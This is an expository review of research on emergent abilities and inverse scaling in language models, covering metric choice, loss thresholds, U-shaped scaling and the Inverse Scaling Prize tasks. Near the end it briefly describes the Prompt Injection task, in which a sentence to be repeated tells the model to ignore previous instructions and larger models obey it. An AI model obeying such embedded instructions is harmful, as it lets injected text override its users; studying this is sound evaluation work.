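Here s is +1 if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score, and −1 if it belongs to a smaller one. The formula divides the range of scores by the median step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The range is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the median step is 10 and the emergence score is 8.5. They report that Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100, and argue that values of 20 or more might also qualify.

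Low scores on short tests make this formula unstable. Suppose that five models have true accuracies of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 40%, which gives an emergence score of 63. On a 50-question test, the four smaller models all score zero about 22% of the time. Three of the four steps are then zero, so the median is zero and the emergence score is infinite, which is above the threshold of 100. If the fourth model instead answers one question correctly, the measured scores are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 40%, and the emergence score is 28, which is below the threshold.

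On a test of 100 questions or fewer, each question is worth at least one point. With only four models, the median of the three steps between neighbouring models is therefore either zero or at least one point. Since the range cannot exceed 100 points, the emergence score cannot exceed 100 unless it is infinite. The threshold then only shows whether at least two of the three neighbouring pairs of models had exactly equal scores.

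### Why probability on the wrong options matters

If discontinuous metrics were the only problem, the Brier score should make multiple-choice results easy to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested this with five model families and twelve benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps by which an evaluator gets from a model's output to its accuracy:

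log-probability of the right option → probability of the right option → its share of the probability on all the options → right or wrong

The first two quantities compare the right option with all the text the model could have produced, while the share compares it only with the benchmark's few wrong options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
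| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability of the right option | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| Right option's share | 50% | 33% |
| Brier score (with the other two options equal) | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Score on the question | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer five times as much probability as the smaller model does, but it gives an attractive wrong answer 15 times as much. It therefore scores better on log-probability but worse on the Brier score and accuracy. This can happen because probability on the right and wrong options tends to rise together as models get larger, though this varies a lot between questions.

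For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Using the plain probability instead didn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlation stayed the same. Only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high when the score was the right option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. The Brier score lowered the correlations only slightly more, and accuracy lowered them again. The metrics followed the same order in most combinations of benchmark and model family.

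Part of the final drop comes from tied scores. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, the other seven tie, and the rank correlation with compute is 0.58 even though the pattern is regular. Ties don't explain the earlier, larger drop, because the probability and the share are both continuous.

This result shows that a continuous metric can remove a jump without making the curve predictable, although the 2023 paper could leave the opposite impression. It also helps explain why bits per byte, which ignores the wrong options, was often less noisy than accuracy in Heineman and colleagues' comparison. To forecast accuracy, however, a developer would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, because an average over the benchmark doesn't show whether a wrong option is more probable than the right one on a given question. Schaeffer and colleagues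 leave open whether anyone can do this well enough. Their study covers only tests scored from the probabilities of given options, so it doesn't show what happens when models write out their answers.

### Which metric is the natural one?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but argues that they still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little use in testing whether a model can add. Wei thinks a smooth substitute metric would matter if it could predict exact match, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the original work on emergence, small models' loss improved, but this was not enough to predict when accuracy would rise.

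Edit distance can score a large arithmetic error as better than a small one. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model is asked for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, the answer 2724 is only one edit away although it is wrong by 7,000. The answer 9699 is wrong by only 25 but needs three edits if each digit is a token. Exact match also ignores the size of the error, so neither metric measures numerical closeness. This is a serious problem if edit distance is supposed to measure skill at addition, but less serious if it is used to estimate p in small models and calculate when exact match will rise.

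In a LessWrong discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one commenter argued that researchers had chosen accuracy before anyone had seen the scaling curves, but had chosen edit distance on tokens afterwards, to explain away a known jump. Any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line under a suitable transformation, so finding a straight line after the fact has no predictive value. Another commenter replied that partial credit for nearly correct answers is an obvious idea, and that teachers may avoid it only because it takes more work. As a fair test, this commenter proposed continuing to use edit distance and the Brier score on new benchmarks to see whether progress stayed smooth.

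Metrics that give partial credit aren't always smooth either. BLEU, a common score for translations, measures how many sequences of one, two, three and four words also occur in a reference translation, and takes the geometric mean of the four results. If one of them is zero, so is the whole score. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word sentence scores zero even if it matches its reference perfectly, because it contains no sequence of four words. BLEU can therefore turn gradual improvement into a sharp rise, which weakens the evidence Berti and colleagues cite for emergence under a continuous metric, a jump in BLEU scores for translation from French to English.

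Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two claims, that a model's usefulness jumps and that nobody could have predicted the jump. If exact match rises from 3% to 77%, the model goes from useless to useful for a user who needs complete answers, and changing the metric does not alter that. A smooth metric can challenge the second claim, but only if it gives a correct forecast from small models alone. The 2023 paper did not attempt such a forecast.

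Schaeffer and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues say in the final version of their paper only that the choice of metric is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. They could not query several of the models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. They acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people value, and they know of no study of whether human judgements of quality have thresholds. They also accept that some abilities may appear abruptly whatever the metric. Later work, including *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, reports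 sharp changes in continuous metrics too.

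## Sudden gains that better measurement does not remove

Some sharp rises remain after an evaluator replaces a right-or-wrong score, such as exact match, with a continuous one. These rises must come from a change in the models themselves, luck in single training runs, or the format of the test.

### Bends in continuous metrics

Wei's reply to the metric argument includes a BIG-Bench task in which models transliterate text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for speech sounds. The loss on the correct answers departed sharply from the trend of the smaller models. On a modified arithmetic task, the loss was only slightly smoother than the usual score. Wei also plotted several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit, and they rose sharply at the same threshold.

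A kink in the loss is better evidence of a sudden gain than a jump in exact match, but with few models and one training run for each, a lucky or unlucky run could create or move the kink.

Wei accepts that a curve might look continuous with enough models of intermediate size, but people still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part. GPT-4's loss was predictable from models with roughly a thousandth of its training compute, while some other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Sometimes results from small models even suggest the opposite of what happens in large ones. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning made small models perform worse than answering directly, but made large models perform much better.

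### A threshold in the loss

A small model trained on a lot of data can reach a lower loss than a large model trained on little, so Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models at equal loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. They used the training loss, which should be close to the test loss because few documents appeared more than once in the training data.

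Scores for all three model sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. On eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the reading test RACE, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the similar Chinese exam test C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With a threshold η, the score above chance is f(L) when the loss L is below η, and zero otherwise. If the amount of training data is fixed and the loss follows L(N) = L_∞ + (N_0/N)^α, scores leave chance at the model size

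N = N_0 · (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

Here L_∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N_0 and α are fitted constants. More data lowers the loss at every size, so smaller models can cross the threshold. This would explain why an ability appears at different sizes in different model families. The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

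To check whether the metric caused the threshold, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The probability began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but at first only to 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model that always chooses A with certainty scores 1.5 when the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without knowing anything about the subject.

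Du and colleagues use the same argument against the LaMDA plots in which Schaeffer and colleagues found no jump in the Brier score. They suspect that the plotted scores were averaged over the answer options. If so, uniform guessing would score 0.16 to 0.25, and only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks. The objection is sound in principle, but whether it applies to these plots depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues computed the scores.

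The threshold result may have other explanations. Both benchmarks with continuous scores are multiple-choice, and a model that suddenly learns to link options to letters would also improve suddenly on continuous metrics. Du and colleagues note that RACE uses a similar prompt format but improves from the start, and they attribute the difference to difficulty. This is evidence against the format explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they did not test MMLU in the full-text form. They report only exact match for the two mathematics benchmarks, so the long flat stretch there could come from the metric.

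They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of these stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks, so the evidence for what happens below the threshold comes mainly from the three large runs. In those runs, scores rose gradually after leaving chance. The threshold is therefore a bend in the curve rather than a jump from no ability to full ability, but a forecast based on the flat part would still miss it.

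### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat average can also hide large changes on individual questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each question by −(1 − q)², where q is the correct option's share of the total probability given to the options. They counted a question as easy if models below the emergence threshold had a high average score on it, and they set this threshold by eye, at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for MMLU.

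On the easiest questions, scores rose with training compute, then fell, and then rose again. On the hardest questions, they fell and then rose. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out. The second rise on the easy questions began at about the threshold, and above it scores rose on both groups.

The table shows how this works on an invented test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each question has four options, and the values are the average share of the probability that goes to the right one.

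| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| 6 (largest) | 65% | 55% | 60% |

Scores on the hard half of the test improve from model 2 onward, but the whole-test average starts to rise only at model 5, when scores on the easy half stop falling.

Swings of this size can occur on real questions. On a question about what is made from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" 37%, 71% and 32% of the probability on the four options. On a hard question about whether two harmless acts were morally wrong, the same models gave the right option 48%, 6% and 29%.

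Wu and Lo suggest that the hard questions contain features that mislead small models, such as a "doesn't" that the models do not account for. For the easy questions, they suggest double descent, in which performance falls when medium-sized models overfit their training data and recovers in larger ones. They did not test either explanation. Overfitting is doubtful because language models usually underfit their training text, as Du and colleagues note.

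The sorting of the questions may have produced part of the pattern, because difficulty was defined using the same small models whose scores were then plotted. If medium-sized models guess confidently, the questions they happen to get right will count as easy and the others as hard. When somewhat larger models guess less confidently, their scores move back towards the middle in both groups. One of the easiest questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models' probabilities fell steadily from 44% on option A, the right answer, to 9% on option D, which looks more like a preference for early letters than knowledge of history. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another, with the options in a new order, would show how much of the pattern is real.

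The pattern also depends on the task and the metric. It did not appear on ARC, HellaSwag or a test of narrative understanding, where scores rise without a jump. On the BIG-Bench arithmetic task and a set of questions in Persian, the declines disappeared when Wu and Lo used the right option's plain probability instead of its share of the total probability across the options.

### Forecasting the rise from the two groups

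Wu and Lo used the pattern to predict accuracy above the threshold from the models below it. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, divides the questions into three groups by difficulty, then fits one curve to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's. It extends both curves to larger models, averages them, and converts the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models.

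On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise in accuracy, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. On a BIG-Bench task about analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that was somewhat too large, while the S-shaped curve predicted no rise. These comparisons rest on plots rather than a table of forecast errors, so it is hard to tell how much better Slice-and-Sandwich is.

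The forecast also relies on choices that would be hard to make without the large models' results. Wu and Lo used a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a second-degree one for the hard questions because those could follow the shapes they had observed. Higher degrees forecast poorly, and a third-degree curve for the easy questions was too flat on the Persian test. Lowering the cutoff for the small models mostly made little difference, but excluding models above 2 × 10^22 FLOP spoiled the fifth-degree forecast on MMLU. They had also placed the original cutoff just before the known jump, and a developer who has only small models doesn't know how close the jump is.

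The method is even harder to use on small benchmarks. A third of a 100-question test is about 33 questions, which gives a standard error of 7.5 points at 25% accuracy. Swings like those in the table would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### How many jumps add up to a smooth loss

Sudden gains on single skills can still produce a smooth test loss, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. In that model, knowledge comes in separate pieces, larger language models learn more of them in order of usefulness, and the avoidable loss after n pieces is proportional to n^−α. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−α. For the Pythia models, the researchers measured an exponent of 0.083, leaving out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. At that value, doubling the number of pieces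 cuts the avoidable loss by less than 6%.

Learning one piece hardly changes the average loss. The share of text on which piece k is useful is proportional to k^−(α+1), and these shares add up to 1. With α = 0.083, piece number 1,000 is useful on about one token in 22,000. If learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats, the average falls by 0.00013 nats, about 1/150 of the variation between seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. A benchmark that tests only this piece would go from failure to success with no visible change in the test loss.

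The model may also explain why scores jump on some benchmarks and not on others. If a test relies on pieces 900 to 1,100, scores will rise abruptly, because models learn those pieces at nearly the same size. Scores will rise steadily over a thousandfold range of sizes if the pieces are spread between 100 and 100,000. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a skill by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text, but they would first need to know which pieces the skill requires.

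Their attempt to find the pieces in a real model gave weak support for the theory. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped tokens whose loss depended on the parameters in a similar way. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that a group's size falls as a power of its rank, with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. These values agree only within the method's uncertainty, which is at least 0.2.

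The formula for data fits less well. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. But the exponent for data is slightly larger in both Kaplan and colleagues' fits (0.095 against 0.076) and the corrected Chinchilla formula (0.366 against 0.348), so at least one of the simplifying assumptions must be wrong. Michaud and colleagues say that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, which their model ignores.

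They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, since language models typically seem to improve gradually. They had only one run per size, so the sharp drops they saw on some tokens could be noise from the random seed. The puzzle experiments show that many jumps can produce a smooth curve, but not that the smooth loss of language models arises this way.

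### A missing component inside the model

Baherwani and colleagues provide some of the strongest recent evidence of abrupt learning, because they changed a model's internals and observed the effect. Besides the repeated sequence of numbers, they tested Pythia models on completing a pattern and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

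At the same time, some attention heads changed how they weighted earlier tokens. Two patterns mattered in the repetition task. One head attended to the token just before the current one, and another attended to the token to be copied. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers ran the checkpoint from just before it, replacing only the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier model could evidently already do most of the remaining computation and lacked only the right attention patterns.

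They then trained a small network on an artificial task in which they knew which input positions mattered. Each output bit depended on whether the number of ones at three of 16 input positions was odd or even. The loss fell in steps separated by plateaus, and the step they examined closely came when two attention heads learned to attend to the three positions for one output bit. When they pushed the network's attention towards the right positions from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

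This task shows why progress can be sudden even with a continuous metric. A network that has found two of the three positions can still do no better than predict a 50% chance that the total is odd, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its best prediction can improve only once it finds all three.

The results concern jumps during the training of small models. As models get larger, the share of successful runs can rise gradually even if each run improves suddenly.

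### The view that scale mainly adds reliability

Others doubt that larger models gain many new abilities. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argues that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. A small model sometimes reasons correctly, and a larger one does so more often and for longer before making an absurd mistake. On this view, a score jumps only because an existing but unreliable ability has become reliable enough for the test to detect.

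nost expects slow improvement everywhere instead of sudden mastery, partly because of the training objective. Raising a token's probability from 1 to 2% reduces the loss as much as raising it from 50 to 100%, so training rewards a model for becoming slightly better at what it does worst. The odd-or-even task is a counterexample. The loss would reward better predictions there too, but a network that has found only some of the positions predicts no better than one that has found none.

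The evidence from real models is mixed. OpenAI researchers reported that only models with about 3 billion parameters could tell the first US president from the second. nost gave smaller GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and checked where the right name ranked among the predictions for each entry. The right name was often in the top ten even when the model's first choice was wrong. This shows that the models had some knowledge their first choices didn't reveal, but perhaps not knowledge of the order of presidents, because a model that only knew which names belong to presidents would also rank the right one fairly high.

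Comparisons between prompting and further training support the view more directly. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. The comparison is not exact, because the smaller model often had more examples to learn from. nost also cites experiments by another blogger, janus, in which GPT models asked to translate French without examples sometimes repeated the French or wrote nothing useful. Larger models may score higher on such a test because they are better at recognising the task, rather than better at translating.

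The post is an unfinished draft from 2021 that its author no longer fully endorses. It names GPT-3's arithmetic as an exception, and a later note adds two BIG-Bench tasks whose scores rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. nost's strongest evidence, tens of thousands of generated texts read over several years, is mostly about fluent writing, where partial success is easy to see. It is weaker evidence about skills such as finding hidden positions, where there may be no partial success.

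### Telling a jump from a rising success rate

If an unreliable ability is improving, the success rate should already be rising in models smaller than those that show the jump, but if the ability is new, the success rate in those smaller models should stay level. In this example, both abilities reach the same success rate in the largest model, and guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time.

| Model | Ability that becomes reliable | Ability that is new |
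|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 (largest) | 12.5% | 12.5% |

On a 50-question test, the three smaller models would all score zero about 21% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second, so seeing three zeros does not reliably distinguish the two cases. With 10,000 attempts per model, spread over many different questions, the expected numbers of successes are 10, 50 and 250 in the first case and 10 for each model in the second. An evaluator could then predict the largest model's 12.5% in the first case by continuing the fivefold increase, but not in the second, where the smaller models' results show no trend.

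On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator should measure the correct option's share of the total probability given to the answer options, rather than its raw probability. This share also has to stay level within groups of questions, because otherwise the opposite trends that Wu and Lo describe may cancel out in the average. The evaluator also needs several seeds at each model size to tell whether the jump comes from the size or from one run.

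None of the results above meets all of these conditions for a jump across model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues come closest for jumps during training, although a probability that stays "very small" could have grown from 0.01% to 1% before the jump, which only a plot of its logarithm would show. Looking inside the model doesn't always settle whether a gain is sudden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points out that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. An evaluator who knew which mechanism to track could predict the change while the success rate was still level.

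## Constructed tasks and scores that fall with model size

On some benchmarks, scores fall steadily as models grow, even with more questions or a less strict metric. The best-known examples come from people who deliberately wrote questions that larger models would get wrong. These falls are usually real, but how much we can learn from them about the models depends on how the questions were constructed.

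### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues offered one first prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 for datasets on which larger language models do worse. They received 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second. Eleven entries won third prizes, one more than planned, and none won a first or second prize. Many entries showed scores falling with model size but did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use, so the lack of first and second prizes does not indicate how steeply the scores fell.

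Contestants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and submitted a plot of the results. The organizers required at least 300 examples, a minimum they based on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which GPT-3's scores clearly rise with model size. They then ran the entries on model families from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not access.

They also had crowd workers answer at least 50 examples from each winning task, because a wrong answer key is the easiest way to produce a falling curve. If someone swaps the labels on a true-or-false test, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 10%. The workers agreed with the labels on 98 to 100% of the sampled examples. (Full agreement on 50 examples is still compatible with an error rate of about 7%, but scattered errors at that rate would only flatten a rising curve, not reverse it.)

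### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by four proposed causes. The table gives a shortened prompt for each.

| Proposed cause | Task | Shortened prompt | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | Write a quote that ends in "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy | fonder |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
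| Distractor task | NeQA | A beagle is not a type of: A. dog, B. pigeon | B | A |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Ten solved examples, then: David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He won $5. Was playing the right decision? | No | Yes |

A strong prior is knowledge from training that outweighs the instruction in the prompt. A larger model has learned the proverb better, so it gives "fonder" a higher probability. In every model family the organizers tested, the largest model scored lower on Memo Trap than the smallest.

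Unwanted imitation means that models learn people's mistakes from the training text. People often misjudge modus tollens, the form of argument in the second row, and the training text may well contain many examples of the error. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that was not part of the contest, contains questions about common misconceptions, such as whether to take antibiotics for a viral infection. In the original experiments, larger models gave fewer correct answers.

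A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to a different answer. NeQA consists of existing multiple-choice questions in which a program inserted "not" after "is", changing the correct option. A model that overlooks the "not" will answer the original question, which is the easier distractor task.

In Hindsight Neglect, all the solved examples in the prompt have correct labels, but the player won every good bet and lost every bad one, so a model can get every example right by looking only at the outcome. In the test questions, the player always wins bad bets and loses good ones. David's bet had an expected value of 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5, or −$46.70, so playing was a mistake even though he won.

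These categories overlap. Wei and colleagues describe a possible distractor task for each of the eleven winners, such as repeating the famous quote in Memo Trap, but call their list speculative. The distractor account also predicts the shape of the curve. Without that prediction it would explain little, because it was fitted to each case after the fact.

### How a better model gets a lower score

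According to this account, small models can do neither task and score at chance. Medium-sized models learn the easier, wrong task and score below chance. Large models learn the real task and score above chance.

NeQA's construction makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a model would answer a share a of the original questions correctly, and takes the "not" into account on a share n of the negated ones, whether or not it knows the answer. With two options, it is right with probability a when it notices the "not" and 1 − a when it overlooks it. Its score is

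score = n·a + (1 − n)(1 − a) = ½ + 2(n − ½)(a − ½)

In the second form, the last bracket is positive for any model that has some knowledge. The score is therefore below one half when the model detects fewer than half of the negations, and in that case every gain in knowledge lowers the score further. The values in this table are invented.

| Model | Original questions right (a) | Negations noticed (n) | Score on negated questions |
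|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 (largest) | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The score falls by 20 points between models 1 and 3 because the models get better at the original questions, not because they lose any ability. Models 1 and 4 both score 50%, but model 1 is guessing and model 4 can answer most of the original questions correctly, so a chance-level score on a test like this is ambiguous.

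Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters scored 43.7, 46.3, 29.0 and 40.0% on NeQA. With 300 questions, each score has a standard error of just under 3 points. The drop from 46.3 to 29.0% is more than four standard errors of the difference, while the gap between the smallest and largest models is less than one. These scores are consistent with the distractor account but do not prove it, because a and n cannot be estimated separately from accuracy alone. Testing the same models on the original questions would provide an estimate of a. Wei and colleagues caution that this test would be imperfect, since the two tasks may affect each other when a prompt contains both.

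Hindsight Neglect has a similar formula. If a model judges a share e of the bets by their expected value and a share o by their outcome, and guesses on the rest, its score is ½ + (e − o)/2. The four PaLM models, from smallest to largest, scored 46.7, 20.0, 44.8 and 88.3%. On this reading, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of bets judged by outcome was 60 percentage points higher than its share judged by expected value. In the largest model, the share judged by expected value was 77 points higher. The drop from 46.7 to 20.0% is about seven standard errors on the task's 315 questions.

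When the real task is easier than the distractor, performance improves with scale and then gets worse. Prompt Injection asks a model to repeat a sentence that itself contains an instruction, such as to ignore previous instructions. The loss on the correct first word fell until about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, as models learned to copy, and then rose. McKenzie and colleagues, who call this pattern inverted-U scaling, attribute the rise to larger models starting to obey the sentence instead of repeating it.

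### What a large number of examples can rule out

NeQA and Hindsight Neglect are the two smallest winning tasks. In the largest, Sig Figs, models must round numbers to a given number of significant figures, and a wrong option rounds to that many decimal places instead. It has 20,897 examples, so the standard error of a score is at most 0.35 points if the examples are independent. PaLM's score fell by 14 points between 1 and 62 billion parameters, 40 times that maximum. Scores also dropped well below chance in most other model families, though not in Chinchilla or Meta's open OPT models, and having too few questions can't explain these drops.

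A task can have many examples but little variety, because contestants often generated the examples from templates. Modus Tollens has 1,236 examples, and the right answer to every one is "Yes". PaLM's scores were 100, 0, 57.7 and 76.0%, and in the other families the small models scored near 100% and the large ones near 0%. McKenzie and colleagues think this imbalance in the answers probably explains the extreme values. A model that says "Yes" to every prompt of this kind scores 100% without using any logic, and one that always says "No" scores 0%. If half of the arguments had been invalid, both would have scored 50%. The 1,236 examples behave almost like one question, so the curve mostly shows when the models' default answer changes.

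Pattern Match Suppression has a different weakness. The model must produce a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends "unexpectedly", without being told what that means. PaLM scored 4.8% at the smallest size and close to zero at the others, which counts as a fall even though the models were failing at every size.

A curve can also fall because of how the evaluator compares two results. McKenzie and colleagues offered contestants a metric that subtracts a model's log-odds on one prompt from its log-odds on another, for instance to detect bias against a group. If models improve on both prompts but faster on the first, the difference grows with size and looks like increasing bias. They asked anyone who used the metric to run control experiments, and no winning entry used it. They cite an earlier result with the same structure, in which OpenAI's Codex models wrote more correct code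 as they grew, including after prompts that contained subtle bugs, but the gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts widened.

The narrow design of these tasks limits what we can conclude from a real fall in scores. NeQA tests only questions with an inserted "not", so falling scores on it don't show that larger models know less about beagles. By the formula above, the scores may fall because larger models know more.

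### Testing larger and newer models

Besides the six U-shaped curves, Wei and colleagues found four that still fell with PaLM 540B and one, for Repetitive Algebra, that rose at every step, from 22.0 to 90.6%. (Repetitive Algebra surrounds a simple equation with examples that tempt a model to copy the most recent answer.)

The upturns were often partial. The largest PaLM model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. McKenzie and colleagues note that the upturn was partial on three of the six.

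The count also depends on how large an upturn has to be to qualify. Prompt Injection counted as falling although its loss improved from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest models. On Into the Unknown, where a model has to pick which piece of information would help answer a question, the score rose by 0.7 points at the last step, less than half the standard error of that rise. The smallest PaLM model is also an odd starting point because it was trained on 40 billion tokens, while the other three were trained on 780 billion.

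Each curve had only four points, so a small mistake could change its shape. The second version of the study, which restored the contest's original prompts, swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, which hid one of the U-shaped curves. A later version reported that scores on Redefine, a task that gives familiar symbols new meanings, kept falling even with a worked example in the prompt, but this result came from an error in the dataset the contest had released.

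In the corrected results, giving the models one worked example changed all four of the remaining curves that fell with model size. Each cell lists the PaLM models' results in order of size, as accuracies in percent except for Prompt Injection, where lower is better.

| Task | No added example | Different example for each question | Same example for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5, 64.7, 56.7, 44.1 | 64.8, 68.2, 67.1, 69.1 | 69.3, 65.2, 64.6, 65.3 |
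| Into the Unknown | 50.4, 49.6, 36.0, 36.7 | 49.3, 50.8, 24.3, 47.9 | 52.2, 50.8, 28.4, 47.5 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 2.7, 1.4, 7.1, 24.4 | 2.8, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3, 1.8, 2.2, 1.7 | 0.1, 0.8, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |

The main result uses the middle column, in which Wei and colleagues paired each question with another example chosen at random from the same dataset. Pattern Match Suppression stayed close to zero with one fixed, hand-written example, so whether a single example is enough evidently depends on which example is used.

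Adding step-by-step reasoning to a worked example in the prompt raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on NeQA from 61.7% to 89.0%. The model could evidently handle most of the negations when it wrote out its reasoning, so its low score with the original prompt was not simply due to a lack of ability. On Sig Figs, the same change lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 32.5%.

With step-by-step prompts, models of every size scored at least 99.4% on Modus Tollens. The 1-billion-parameter model's 99.6% is suspicious, because with the same kind of prompt it scored only 4.5% on Memo Trap and 0.8% on the typo-copying task. The model may have copied "Yes" from the worked example.

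Later models do well on several of the tasks, but not all. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown, but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three GPT-3 sizes and GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reran nine of the eleven tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, three reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most results on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were close to 100%. These results show that models from 2025 could do these tasks, but they don't show at what model size performance recovered, because the experiment varied the length of the reasoning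 rather than the size of the model.

### Picking the steepest curves

Anyone who searches through enough tasks will find some on which scores fall by chance. If a researcher checks 200 tasks that have no trend, using a test for falling scores with a 5% false positive rate, about ten will wrongly appear to have falling scores.

The steepest of the falls will look convincing. Suppose each task compares a small and a large model on separate sets of 300 questions, and both models have a true accuracy of 50%. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of 4.1 points, and the largest chance fall across 200 such tasks averages about 11 points. On new questions, the expected fall on that task is zero. Picking out the steepest falls also exaggerates real trends, since a task with a true fall of 5 points is more likely to be noticed when chance makes it look like 12.

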